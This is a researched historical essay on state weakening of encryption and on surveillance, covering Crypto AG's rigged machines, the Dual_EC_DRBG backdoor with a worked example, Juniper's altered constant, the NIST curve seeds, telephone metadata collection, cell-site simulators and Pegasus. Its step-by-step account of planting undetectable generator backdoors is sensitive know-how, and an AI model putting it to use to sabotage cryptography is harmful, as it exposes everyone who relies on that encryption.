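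Researchers announced the FREAK attack in March. The attacker intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to request export-grade RSA. The server sends back a 512-bit public key, the largest that the old rules had allowed. A browser should reject a weak key it did not request, but a programming mistake made Apple's Safari, Android's built-in browser and several others accept it. The attacker then factorises the key, which took about seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could factorise it once and then read or alter connections for weeks. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export keys, including the one for the NSA's public website.

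Logjam, announced that May, worked in a similar way against Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. It used a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a correctly written browser was at risk if it accepted 512-bit numbers. The researchers spent a week on calculations for the one modulus that most of the vulnerable servers shared, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. This put about 7% of the million most popular websites at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone used either attack before researchers announced it. Browser makers responded by refusing the short keys, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

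## 1951 to 2018: encryption products weakened at the source

The export rules weakened encryption openly, since any foreign buyer could find out that a browser used 40-bit keys. By contrast, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged much of what it sold.

Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from two leaked internal histories, one by the CIA and one by the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Miller (2020) reported their contents in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* for the Washington Post, which worked with the German broadcaster ZDF. The newspaper printed only excerpts, so outsiders cannot check most of the details. The agencies were also writing about their own greatest success, so their accounts may be too favorable.

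### Hagelin's understanding with the codebreakers

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, made his fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in huge numbers. He became friends with William Friedman, the most famous American codebreaker of his generation. By the CIA's account, the two men made a deal over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved and offer everyone else older, weaker ones. In return, the US government would pay him up to $700,000 for the sales he lost.

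American officials argued for years over whether to honour the bargain, but Hagelin kept to it from the start. In 1960 the CIA paid him $855,000 to renew it and added a retainer of $70,000 a year. Evidence for the early understanding comes from Friedman's papers as well as the leak. The NSA declassified thousands of these papers in 2015, including partly blacked-out reports of his talks with Hagelin in the 1950s.

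### How a rigged machine passes its tests

Hagelin's mechanical machines produced a long stream of changing numbers and used each number to encipher one letter. In the M-209, six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions turned together, so the stream repeated only after 101,405,850 letters. A suspicious customer could open the case and count the pins. In an electronic machine, circuits replaced the wheels, and it was much harder to see how the machine produced the stream.

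According to the CIA history, Peter Jenks of the NSA realised that circuits could produce a stream that looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency to exploit. The repetition let codebreakers cancel the stream out, as the British had done with the Lorenz cipher. The NSA designed the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto AG released in 1967.

A government that bought such a machine could test whether every symbol came up equally often and whether the output had any obvious pattern. Passing those tests does not prove that nobody else can predict the output. The decimal digits of pi pass such tests, for example, but anyone who recognises them can work out the next digit.

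A designer can also secretly shrink the effective key. Suppose customers set a 120-bit key, but the circuits combine its bits so that only 2^40 different streams can come out. The key looks far too long to search, but a codebreaker who knows the trick has only about a trillion streams to try, which takes a fast machine about a second. The published excerpts do not include the algorithms, so it is unclear which models used which trick. They do record that Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies recruited in 1979 to guide the company's designs, wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if anyone found them.

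The company's own engineers were harder to fool. In 1977 Crypto AG dismissed one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. He had apparently repaired the machines in Damascus on his own initiative. Mengia Caflisch, who joined the next year, designed a cipher so strong that managers stopped production when they found out. The company had already built fifty machines with it, and sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

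### The purchase of 1970

Hagelin was in his late seventies by 1970, and the Americans worried about who would control the company after him. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that the CIA and the BND signed a secret agreement in Munich that year to run it together. The agencies bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership through a law firm in Liechtenstein. Nearly all the staff believed they worked for an ordinary Swiss business.

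The CIA and the NSA were bickering even as the purchase drew near, according to *As the U.S. spied on the world, the CIA and NSA bickered* (Miller, 2020). The Germans were uneasy about selling rigged machines to allies, whom the Americans were happy to spy on. The company made a profit, which the CIA and the BND split each year. According to the BND's history, its officers handed over the American share in cash in an underground car park.

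### Who bought the machines, and what the agencies read

More than 120 countries used the company's equipment at some point. Buyers included Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina, the Vatican and several NATO members. A few favoured governments got machines without the weaknesses. According to The Diplomat (2020), the Soviet Union and China avoided the equipment and relied on their own cryptography, so the operation never gave the CIA direct access to its two main adversaries' messages.

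During the hostage crisis of 1979, the weakened machines let the NSA follow what Iran's leaders were telling their diplomats. In 1982 the United States passed Argentine military messages to Britain during the Falklands War. In 1986 the agencies intercepted Libyan officials congratulating one another on the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. The CIA history claims that in the 1980s Crypto AG's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decrypted. In a passage quoted by The Daily Beast, its authors sound amused that customers were "paying good money" for machines that let the Americans and West Germans read their secrets.

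Several customers grew suspicious but kept buying. After the Falklands War, Argentina concluded that its machines were compromised. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and the Argentines accepted his explanation. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of the company's salesmen, and held him for nine months. Buehler knew nothing about the CIA's role. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that bought his release.

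Fearing exposure, the Germans sold their half to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the company's machines, and some governments cancelled or suspended their contracts. Others did not, and by the CIA's account Iran resumed its purchases almost at once. Governments could not easily replace machines their staff had been trained to use, and the company always had a plausible denial ready. The CIA kept the business until 2018, when two companies bought its assets. By then many customers had moved from encryption machines to software.

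### What governments have confirmed

When the story came out in February 2020, the CIA and the BND declined to comment, but officials in neither country disputed that the documents were genuine. Bernd Schmidbauer, who had coordinated Germany's intelligence services in the early 1990s, confirmed the operation on television. The details still came largely from the agencies' private histories.

Switzerland has gone further. Its parliament's intelligence oversight committee opened an inquiry within days and published its findings that November. According to a summary translated by Electrospaces (2020), the committee found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG, had used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications, and had not told the responsible minister. In a statement quoted by The Local (2020), parliament held the government partly responsible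 because the company had exported "vulnerable" machines for years.

From 2002, Swiss spies could read messages from the rigged devices, Swissinfo reports, but the ministers in office in 2020 learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, thought the arrangement had served the country, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. The lawyer Oliver Diggelmann called it a clear breach of Swiss neutrality, because Switzerland had acted as America's "sidekick" against other states. Laurent Goetschel, a political scientist, thought the question of neutrality arose only if the authorities had known. The inquiry established that part of the state knew for 26 years and hid it from the rest.

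### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A weakness in a public standard can reach far more users than one in a single firm's machines. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The design of one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, allowed for a secret master key.

Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, and even the best cipher is useless if an attacker can predict the key. Most software gets these numbers from a generator, which starts with a little real unpredictability, such as the timing of keystrokes, and stores it as a secret number called the state. The generator then repeatedly uses the current state to calculate an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs and the keys made from them.

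Dual_EC_DRBG does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation. A rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives a point written sQ. This is quick to calculate even when s is enormous, but finding s from Q and sQ is, as far as anyone knew at the time, impossible in practice on an ordinary computer. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. When the state is s, the generator does two things:

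- It calculates sQ, takes the point's horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and releases the other 240 as output.
- It calculates sP and keeps that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

On this curve, P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. A user who reads P and Q in the standard has no way to find d. But whoever picked the points could have chosen d first and calculated one point from the other. That person needs only one full output to break the generator:

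1. Try all 2^16, or 65,536, values for the 16 missing bits. About half of them give a point that lies on the curve, and one of these is sQ (or its mirror image, which works equally well).
2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state.
3. Calculate what the generator would release next from each candidate state, and keep the one that matches the real output.

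The trick also works with the remainders that Malcolm Williamson used for his key exchange. Suppose Q is 5, P is 10, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Then d is 3, because 5^3 = 125 leaves a remainder of 10. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5^7, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10^7, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows d can calculate the next state without knowing the current one, because 17^3 = 4,913 also leaves a remainder of 14.

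As with Hagelin's machines, testing the output does not reveal the problem. In *Corrupted Oracle*, systemslibrarian built a working version of the backdoor to show that such a generator can pass all the standard statistical tests.

A spy could collect the generator's output without breaking into anything. When a browser connects to a website, both sides send a random number unencrypted, and the server may use the next numbers from the same generator for its secret key. The difficulty of the attack depended on small choices by programmers. A mistake in one widely used library stopped Dual_EC_DRBG from running at all, while one version of RSA's library released enough output for an attacker who knew d to break a connection in seconds.

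### From standard to scandal

The NSA wrote the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and promoted it to standards committees in the mid-2000s. It was hundreds of times slower than the alternatives, and cryptographers had shown by 2006 that its output was slightly uneven. Nobody explained the origin of the two elliptic-curve points it relied on. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products had to use the published pair to get government certification.

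At least some committee members saw the danger early. In 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described how to keep such a key and how to prevent anyone from keeping one. The wider profession heard about the danger in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a conference in California. They had made their own pair of points with a known d and used it to recover the state from about 32 bytes of output. They did not accuse NIST or the NSA of doing the same, and they proposed picking fresh points and releasing fewer bits each time.

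NIST kept the generator in its standard for years after that. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence commercial products and make them exploitable. The New York Times reported that internal memos pointed to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST immediately advised against using it, and RSA, a large security company, gave its customers the same advice.

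That December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in its software library. RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products. This did not rule out that it had taken the money without understanding the reason for the payment. NIST proposed removing the generator from its standard in 2014 and published a version without it in 2015.

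Early in 2015 Michael Wertheimer, until recently the NSA's director of research, wrote in a mathematicians' journal that the agency should have dropped its support as soon as researchers found the possible backdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He did not say that the NSA had kept d, and nobody has published d. The claim that this was a deliberate backdoor is therefore still an inference, but a strong one, because the design, the unexplained points, the reported payment and the leaked memos all fit it.

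The general method soon became public, but it stayed in use. For six years after the Microsoft researchers' talk, anyone could have read how the backdoor might work, but companies kept shipping it because standards and default settings are easy to leave alone.

### Someone changes Juniper's constant

One of those companies was Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. Businesses and government departments used its NetScreen firewalls to link their offices through encrypted connections. In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the firewalls' software. Juniper replaced the standard's Q with its own and passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the bits an attacker needs. But a programming mistake made the software skip the second generator, so the firewalls sent out raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG.

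In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and changed Q. The intruder could leave P alone, pick a secret number e, and set Q to eP. The intruder could then easily calculate d, the number for which d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of points on the curve. After the change, anyone who knew d and could tap a customer's connection could decrypt the traffic, while anyone who had held the key to Juniper's original Q lost access. The firewalls worked as before, and the new Q looked as random as the old one. In 2014 an intruder added a master password disguised as ordinary debugging code.

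Juniper did not find the changes until December 2015, more than three years after they were made. It did not publicly identify the intruder. According to a 2020 Reuters report, Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government was responsible and had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA. In 2021 Bloomberg, relying on unnamed sources, linked the change to Chinese state hackers. No public evidence shows that the NSA could exploit Juniper's original Q, so the agency itself may never have benefited from these firewalls.

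The case exposes a gap in the "nobody but us" argument. The NSA could reasonably expect that no rival would ever calculate d from the standard's two points, but the rival did not need to. The design already had a place for a master key, so the rival could install its own by replacing one of the points.

### The seeds that aroused suspicion

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair led people to re-examine other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST had adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and one of them, P-256, later protected a large share of web connections. Each curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated using remainders after division by a large prime. The NSA had chosen a 160-bit number, called a seed, for each curve, and b was derived from the seed with the hash function SHA-1.

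The hash was meant to stop anyone from picking b directly. But a designer could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only he knew about. If one curve in a million were weak, he would need about a million attempts. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) estimated how much computation such sabotage would take. It did not claim that anyone had sabotaged NIST's curves.

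Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied the seeds, remembered that they came from hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). His computer had been replaced, and none of the phrases he tried gave the right numbers. He died in early 2023. That year the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original wording, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity.

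Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, explained why he did not share the suspicion. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that, for it to be true, the NSA would have needed to know of a very large class of weak curves that no outsider had found since. A weak curve would also be a poor backdoor for an agency that wanted sole access, because any foreign mathematician who discovered the weak class could attack the curve as easily as the NSA. Using the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, by contrast, requires a secret key. Valsorda also found the earlier scandal oddly comforting, because Dual_EC_DRBG had looked wrong from the beginning and its makers had to pay for its adoption. This suggested to him that the NSA was rather bad at backdoors.

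### What Claude found

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to find out how the NSA had made the seeds. The employee did not mention the joke. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Claude found the answer in under half an hour.

Claude guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used one of the random-number generators that came with the C programming language, and checked 34 possible arrangements against the published values. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. A common generator called lrand48 would produce this pattern because it has a 48-bit state and releases only the top 31 bits. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that the pattern would occur by chance once in 5,810 times.

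The seeds for P-256 and its sister curves contained less of each output, so Claude used lattice reduction, a standard method for such problems, to reconstruct the generator's state. The generator multiplies its state by a constant, adds a second constant and keeps the remainder, which is as easy to do backwards as forwards. Claude ran it back to its starting point and found a clock reading, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. All ten seeds of this type, five from NIST's standard and five from a related banking standard, led back to times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

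This would be an unsafe way to make a secret key, since an attacker could try every second of the year. But the seeds were never secret, and their predictability now lets anyone repeat the process. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he wrote his own program and got the same numbers.

The finding leaves very little room for a hidden choice. If the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 2^26 possibilities) and any of the first 16 usable curves from each run, it would have had about 2^30 curves to choose from. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed about 2^70 choices. With only 2^30, the NSA could have found a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but not a much rarer one. A weakness that common would affect an enormous number of curves, so, as Koblitz and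 Menezes argued, outsiders would probably have noticed it.

The program passed over about half of the usable candidates, including the 876th in the P-256 run, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda knows why. Valsorda suspects a bug or an extra step that used up random numbers. One seed for another family of curves is still unexplained, and so are the base points (the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys) of four NIST curves. These gaps are too small to support the old suspicion, but the evidence doesn't completely disprove it.

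The seeds also have no bearing on whether the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves generally, which it could have exploited whatever seeds it picked. That question came up again in December 2026, after AI systems found new weaknesses in cryptography. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the agency already had an expensive attack on 256-bit curves by 2015, citing the absence of P-256 from the algorithms it approved that year for top secret information. But an agency might also drop a curve just for a larger safety margin, and no document or official has confirmed Wang's theory.

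## 2001 to 2026: surveillance methods used before courts and the public knew

The weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines and in Dual_EC_DRBG were technical secrets that a good mathematician could in principle uncover. After 2001, American agencies also adopted surveillance methods that relied on fairly familiar technology. The agencies hid how widely they used these methods and how they interpreted the law that supposedly allowed them, so for years almost nobody could challenge the surveillance in court.

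### A record of every call

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant and to collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Telephone metadata includes which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The NSA at first collected the telephone records on the president's authority alone. That changed after the New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. The telephone companies grew nervous about handing over records without a court order, so the government sought one from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which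 meets in secret and normally hears only from the government's lawyers.

On 11 May 2006 USA Today reported the collection of telephone records, but the government did not confirm the story. Thirteen days later Judge Malcolm Howard signed the first order authorizing the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Howard did not explain his reasoning in the ten-page order. Congress had debated renewing Section 215 for months, with no public discussion of the plan to use it to collect records of nearly everyone's calls.

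From then on, the companies had to send the NSA their new records every day and could not tell their customers. Most of the records were of calls within the United States, including local ones. They did not include names or the location of the mast a mobile phone was using, but the government could look up the names by other means. The NSA deleted the records after five years unless they had turned up in a search.

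### Three hops from a suspect

Analysts searched the records by "contact chaining". They began with a "seed", a telephone number that one of 22 designated NSA officials reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. In the first hop, the software listed every number that had been in contact with the seed. The second hop added every number in contact with those, and the third repeated the step.

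The lists grow quickly. If every number has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 5,625 = 421,875. Under the same assumptions, the almost 300 seeds the NSA used in 2012 would bring in more than 120 million numbers.

Friends and relatives share many contacts, which slows this growth, but a busy number such as a pharmacy's can connect thousands of strangers. Figures from a later, narrower version of the programme suggest that busy numbers have the larger effect. PCLOB found that in 2018, 14 court orders limited to two hops produced 434 million records about more than 19 million telephone numbers. Each order therefore covered an average of about 1.4 million numbers, compared with 5,625 in the simple calculation.

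In late 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without first showing that they suspected anyone. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log searches of the store.

### How everyone's records became relevant

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first explained its reading of Section 215 in its *Amended Memorandum Opinion* of August 2013, seven years after Howard's order. The court reasoned that terrorists use telephones, so the companies' records must include some of their calls. Nobody can identify those calls until an analyst has a suspect's number and traces its past connections. If the NSA waited until then to ask for records, most of the past connections would be lost. The court held that the whole collection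 was relevant because the NSA needed all of it to find the part that mattered.

The secret court saw no constitutional problem either. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court had ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled, because he had already given them to the telephone company. The secret court reasoned that if one caller has no right to keep such numbers private, neither do millions of callers. It added that Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 after the government offered members a classified explanation of the programme, and it thought it unnecessary to ask how many members had read the explanation.

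PCLOB rejected this reading by three votes to two. The majority called the relevance argument circular and unlimited. It also pointed out that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, that the law covered records a company already had, not future ones, and that it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them.

The US government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013) sets out the official defence. The government argued that the programme closed a gap exposed by the 2001 attacks, because it could show whether a known terrorist abroad was in touch with someone in the United States. It said that nobody could use the programme to listen to calls, and that no person ever saw the vast majority of the records. It also said that fourteen judges had approved the programme, and that it had reported its mistakes to them and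 to Congress. It denied that its argument would let it collect medical or library records in the same way, saying that telephone records are unusual because investigators need the connections between them.

The safeguards had sometimes failed. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the reasonable suspicion standard. PCLOB attributed such failures to the programme's size and complexity, and found no sign of bad faith.

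### A false answer and a leaked order

On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden and the rest of the Senate Intelligence Committee already knew that this was untrue. FAS's *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that the committee shared the blame for deceiving the public, because it could have warned, without revealing any secrets, that the record contained errors.

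Edward Snowden's first leak contradicted Clapper's answer within three months. On 5 June *The Guardian* published a court order that required Verizon, a telephone company, to hand over all its call records every day. Clapper told a television interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later apologised to the committee's chair for a "clearly erroneous" answer, according to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*, and said he had misunderstood the question, which is hard to reconcile with his first explanation.

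The government had kept the programme officially secret for more than eleven years. A newspaper had reported on it in 2006, but the unconfirmed story was of little use in court. In February 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a related NSA programme because the people suing could not prove that the agency had intercepted their messages. The leaked order gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group and Verizon customer, the proof that those challengers had lacked, and it sued six days later.

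### What the records were worth

In December 2013 the President's Review Group concluded that the NSA's telephone records programme was not essential to preventing attacks. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Between 2006 and 2009 the NSA had passed other agencies about 2,900 telephone numbers as leads. The records mostly gave investigators further contacts of people the FBI already knew about, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection.

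PCLOB knew of one case in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin. He and three other men were convicted over $10,900 sent to a Somali terrorist group. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but found that the programme had broken the surveillance law and might have violated the Constitution. The judges also examined the classified file and found that the government had not needed the telephone records to justify tapping Moalin's phone. They said the file contradicted any public statements by officials that suggested otherwise.

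The ACLU won its appeal in May 2015, when the Second Circuit held in *ACLU et al v Clapper* (2015) that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the programme was constitutional. The judges stressed how much metadata can reveal. For example, a call to a hotline may show that the caller is a victim of rape or is considering suicide. Section 215 expired on 1 June, as the ACLU notes, and the next day Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request records within two hops of a suspect.

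In 2018 the NSA began deleting everything it had collected through this narrower programme under the new law, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. According to PCLOB, the NSA suspended the programme early in 2019, citing its limited intelligence value, its cost and these errors. The programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, notes that it led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information, and to one significant investigation. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

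Secrecy let officials describe the programme as vital for years before anyone independent examined its results. The government could still argue that catching a few plots it would otherwise have missed would have justified the programme, but after eighteen years it had little evidence to support that argument.

### Searching recorded speech

In May 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents Snowden leaked, that the NSA had been using computers to search recorded speech for words since about 2004. Metadata shows who called whom, but not what they said. Without computer searches, someone has to listen to the recordings to learn that, and a linguist listening eight hours a day needs 125 working days to get through 1,000 hours of calls.

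The software relied on an early form of machine learning. Engineers trained a statistical model on many hours of transcribed speech. The model estimated which speech sounds each tiny slice of a new recording was likely to contain, and a second model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. The resulting transcript contained many mistakes, but an analyst could search it for a word such as "detonator" and listen only to the passages that came up.

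The documents described searches of calls from Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America. They did not make clear how much the NSA used the software on Americans' calls. Such software is most useful to an agency that records everything. A year earlier, *The Intercept* had reported that the NSA was recording nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keeping the audio for up to a month.

The NSA may not have been far ahead technically. Universities and companies published research on speech recognition throughout this period, much of it with military funding, and some firms sold similar software to call centres. The more important secret was that the agency had largely overcome the shortage of listeners, which had limited how many private conversations it could monitor.

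### A false phone mast

Local police also acquired a secret surveillance tool, the cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after a model made by the Harris Corporation. It exploits the way a mobile phone searches for the best nearby mast.

1. The simulator transmits a strong signal that imitates one of the phone company's masts, and phones in the area try to connect to it.
2. It asks each phone for the identity number on its SIM card, and the phone answers.
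3. It releases the phones the police are not looking for. For the one they want, it measures the direction and strength of the signal while officers drive around, until the readings narrow the position down to a building or even a single flat.

Older 2G networks required a phone to prove its identity to the mast without requiring the mast to do the same. Later networks corrected this, but many phones still gave out their identity before checking the mast, and a simulator could sometimes push them back to 2G. The simulator also collected the identity numbers of all the other phones nearby and could interrupt their calls.

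Daniel Rigmaiden did much to expose cell-site simulators while he was in jail. He had been filing fraudulent tax returns, and in 2008 the FBI tracked him down through the mobile broadband card in his laptop. He studied thousands of pages of documents to work out how agents had found him, and prosecutors eventually conceded that the agents had used a simulator.

The FBI required police departments to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could buy the equipment. Its agreement with the sheriff of Erie County, New York, became public in 2015. It required him to seek the dismissal of a criminal case if the FBI requested this to protect the secret. The FBI argued that criminals who learned how the devices worked would find ways to avoid them.

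Prosecutors gave up evidence because of non-disclosure agreements covering cell-site simulators. In a Baltimore robbery case in 2014, a detective refused to say how police had found a suspect's phone. Judge Barry Williams told him he had no such agreement with the court and threatened to hold him in contempt. The prosecutors then withdrew the phone and a gun as evidence. In Tallahassee, a man who faced at least four years in prison for robbery received six months' probation after a judge ordered police to show the simulator to his lawyers. Baltimore's police had used simulators about 4,300 times by 2015, often under court orders that did not mention them and required less evidence than a warrant.

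In September 2015 the Justice Department told its agents to get a warrant before using cell-site simulators, except in emergencies and other exceptional cases. Agents also had to delete bystanders' data, at least daily when tracking a known phone. Several states, including Washington and California, passed their own warrant laws, and appeals courts in Maryland and the District of Columbia ruled that police had needed warrants. The federal rules were departmental policy, however, and in 2023 an inspector general found that the Secret Service and immigration investigators had not always followed their own departments' rules.

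### Watching a city from the air

In January 2016 a small aircraft began circling over Baltimore with wide-angle cameras. It belonged to Persistent Surveillance Systems, whose founder, Ross McNutt, had developed similar technology for the Air Force to find people planting bombs in Iraq. The cameras photographed up to about 30 square miles once a second. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could start at the scene of a shooting, follow a dot back to where it had come from or forward to where it went, and then look for the same person on street cameras.

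The police did not tell the city council or the public defenders about the flights. A private donor paid for them, so the council never had to vote on the money. *Bloomberg Businessweek* revealed the project in August 2016, after about 300 hours of flying.

Baltimore tried again in 2020, this time openly. A federal appeals court ruled 8–7 in 2021 that police had violated the Constitution by searching the images without a warrant. The crucial point, as with the telephone records, was that police had recorded everyone in advance and could later reconstruct the movements of anyone who interested them. The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company.

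### Buying what the law protects

*Carpenter* dealt with records that the government forces a company to hand over. Agencies' lawyers concluded that the ruling did not apply to data sold on the open market, and by 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress that it needed no warrant to buy phone location data.

The data comes largely from advertising. Many apps send a phone's location and an identifier for the phone to companies that sell or target advertisements. Brokers collect and resell these reports. The reports usually leave out names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office is easy to connect to its owner. *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026) calls this the data broker loophole and notes that brokers also sell profiles drawn from utility bills, car registrations and credit records.

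In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA admitted that it also buys, without a warrant, records of internet connections within the United States. These records show which computers exchanged data and when, so they can reveal which websites someone visited. Officials reply that anyone can buy such data, including foreign governments, and that it would be odd if only American agencies could not. But a panel of government advisers had warned in 2022 that such data could expose intimate details about nearly everyone and help someone to blackmail or stalk them.

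Agencies can buy much the same sort of data that Congress stopped them from collecting in bulk in 2015. The House passed a ban on such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026, 133 organisations asked Congress to require a warrant, according to Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance*. They worried that AI would make the data far easier to search, a concern that also lay behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the FBI was buying Americans' phone locations that spring. By then, President Trump had dismissed all three Democrats on PCLOB, the board that had exposed how little the telephone programme achieved.

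### The law at the end of 2026

Reformers hoped to close the loophole when Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans who were in touch with those foreigners, and can then search the collection for a particular American's messages.

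Section 702 expired in June 2026, but surveillance under it continued. Existing orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, and the secret court had approved a new set in March (Laperruque 2026, *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The House had voted in April for a renewal without a warrant requirement, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In November two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, angered privacy advocates by pressing for a renewal before the new Congress met (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

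The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts about 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. The FBI used 7,413 search terms relating to Americans, up from 5,518, while the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724. The report has no section on purchased data, so it doesn't show whether agencies now learn more about Americans by buying data than by using the legal powers it covers.

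### Renting a way into a phone

Governments can also buy software that breaks into phones. The best known is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to government agencies under export licences from Israel's defence ministry. Once installed, it can copy messages, switch on the microphone and report the phone's location. Encryption does not protect the victim's messages, because Pegasus reads them on the phone itself, in the same readable form the owner sees.

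Some attacks need no mistake by the victim. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found one that arrived as an iPhone message containing what looked like an animated picture. The phone processed the file automatically, and a flaw in old image-decompression code let the attackers build a small computer out of more than 70,000 simple logical steps and use it to take over the phone. Apple fixed the flaw within a week of learning about it. Until then, a customer with no researchers of its own could have bought the attack and used it.

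NSO says its customers use Pegasus against terrorists and serious criminals, but investigators have also found it on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries. In November 2021 the US government restricted American exports to the company. The FBI had bought a Pegasus licence, but said it had only tested the software.

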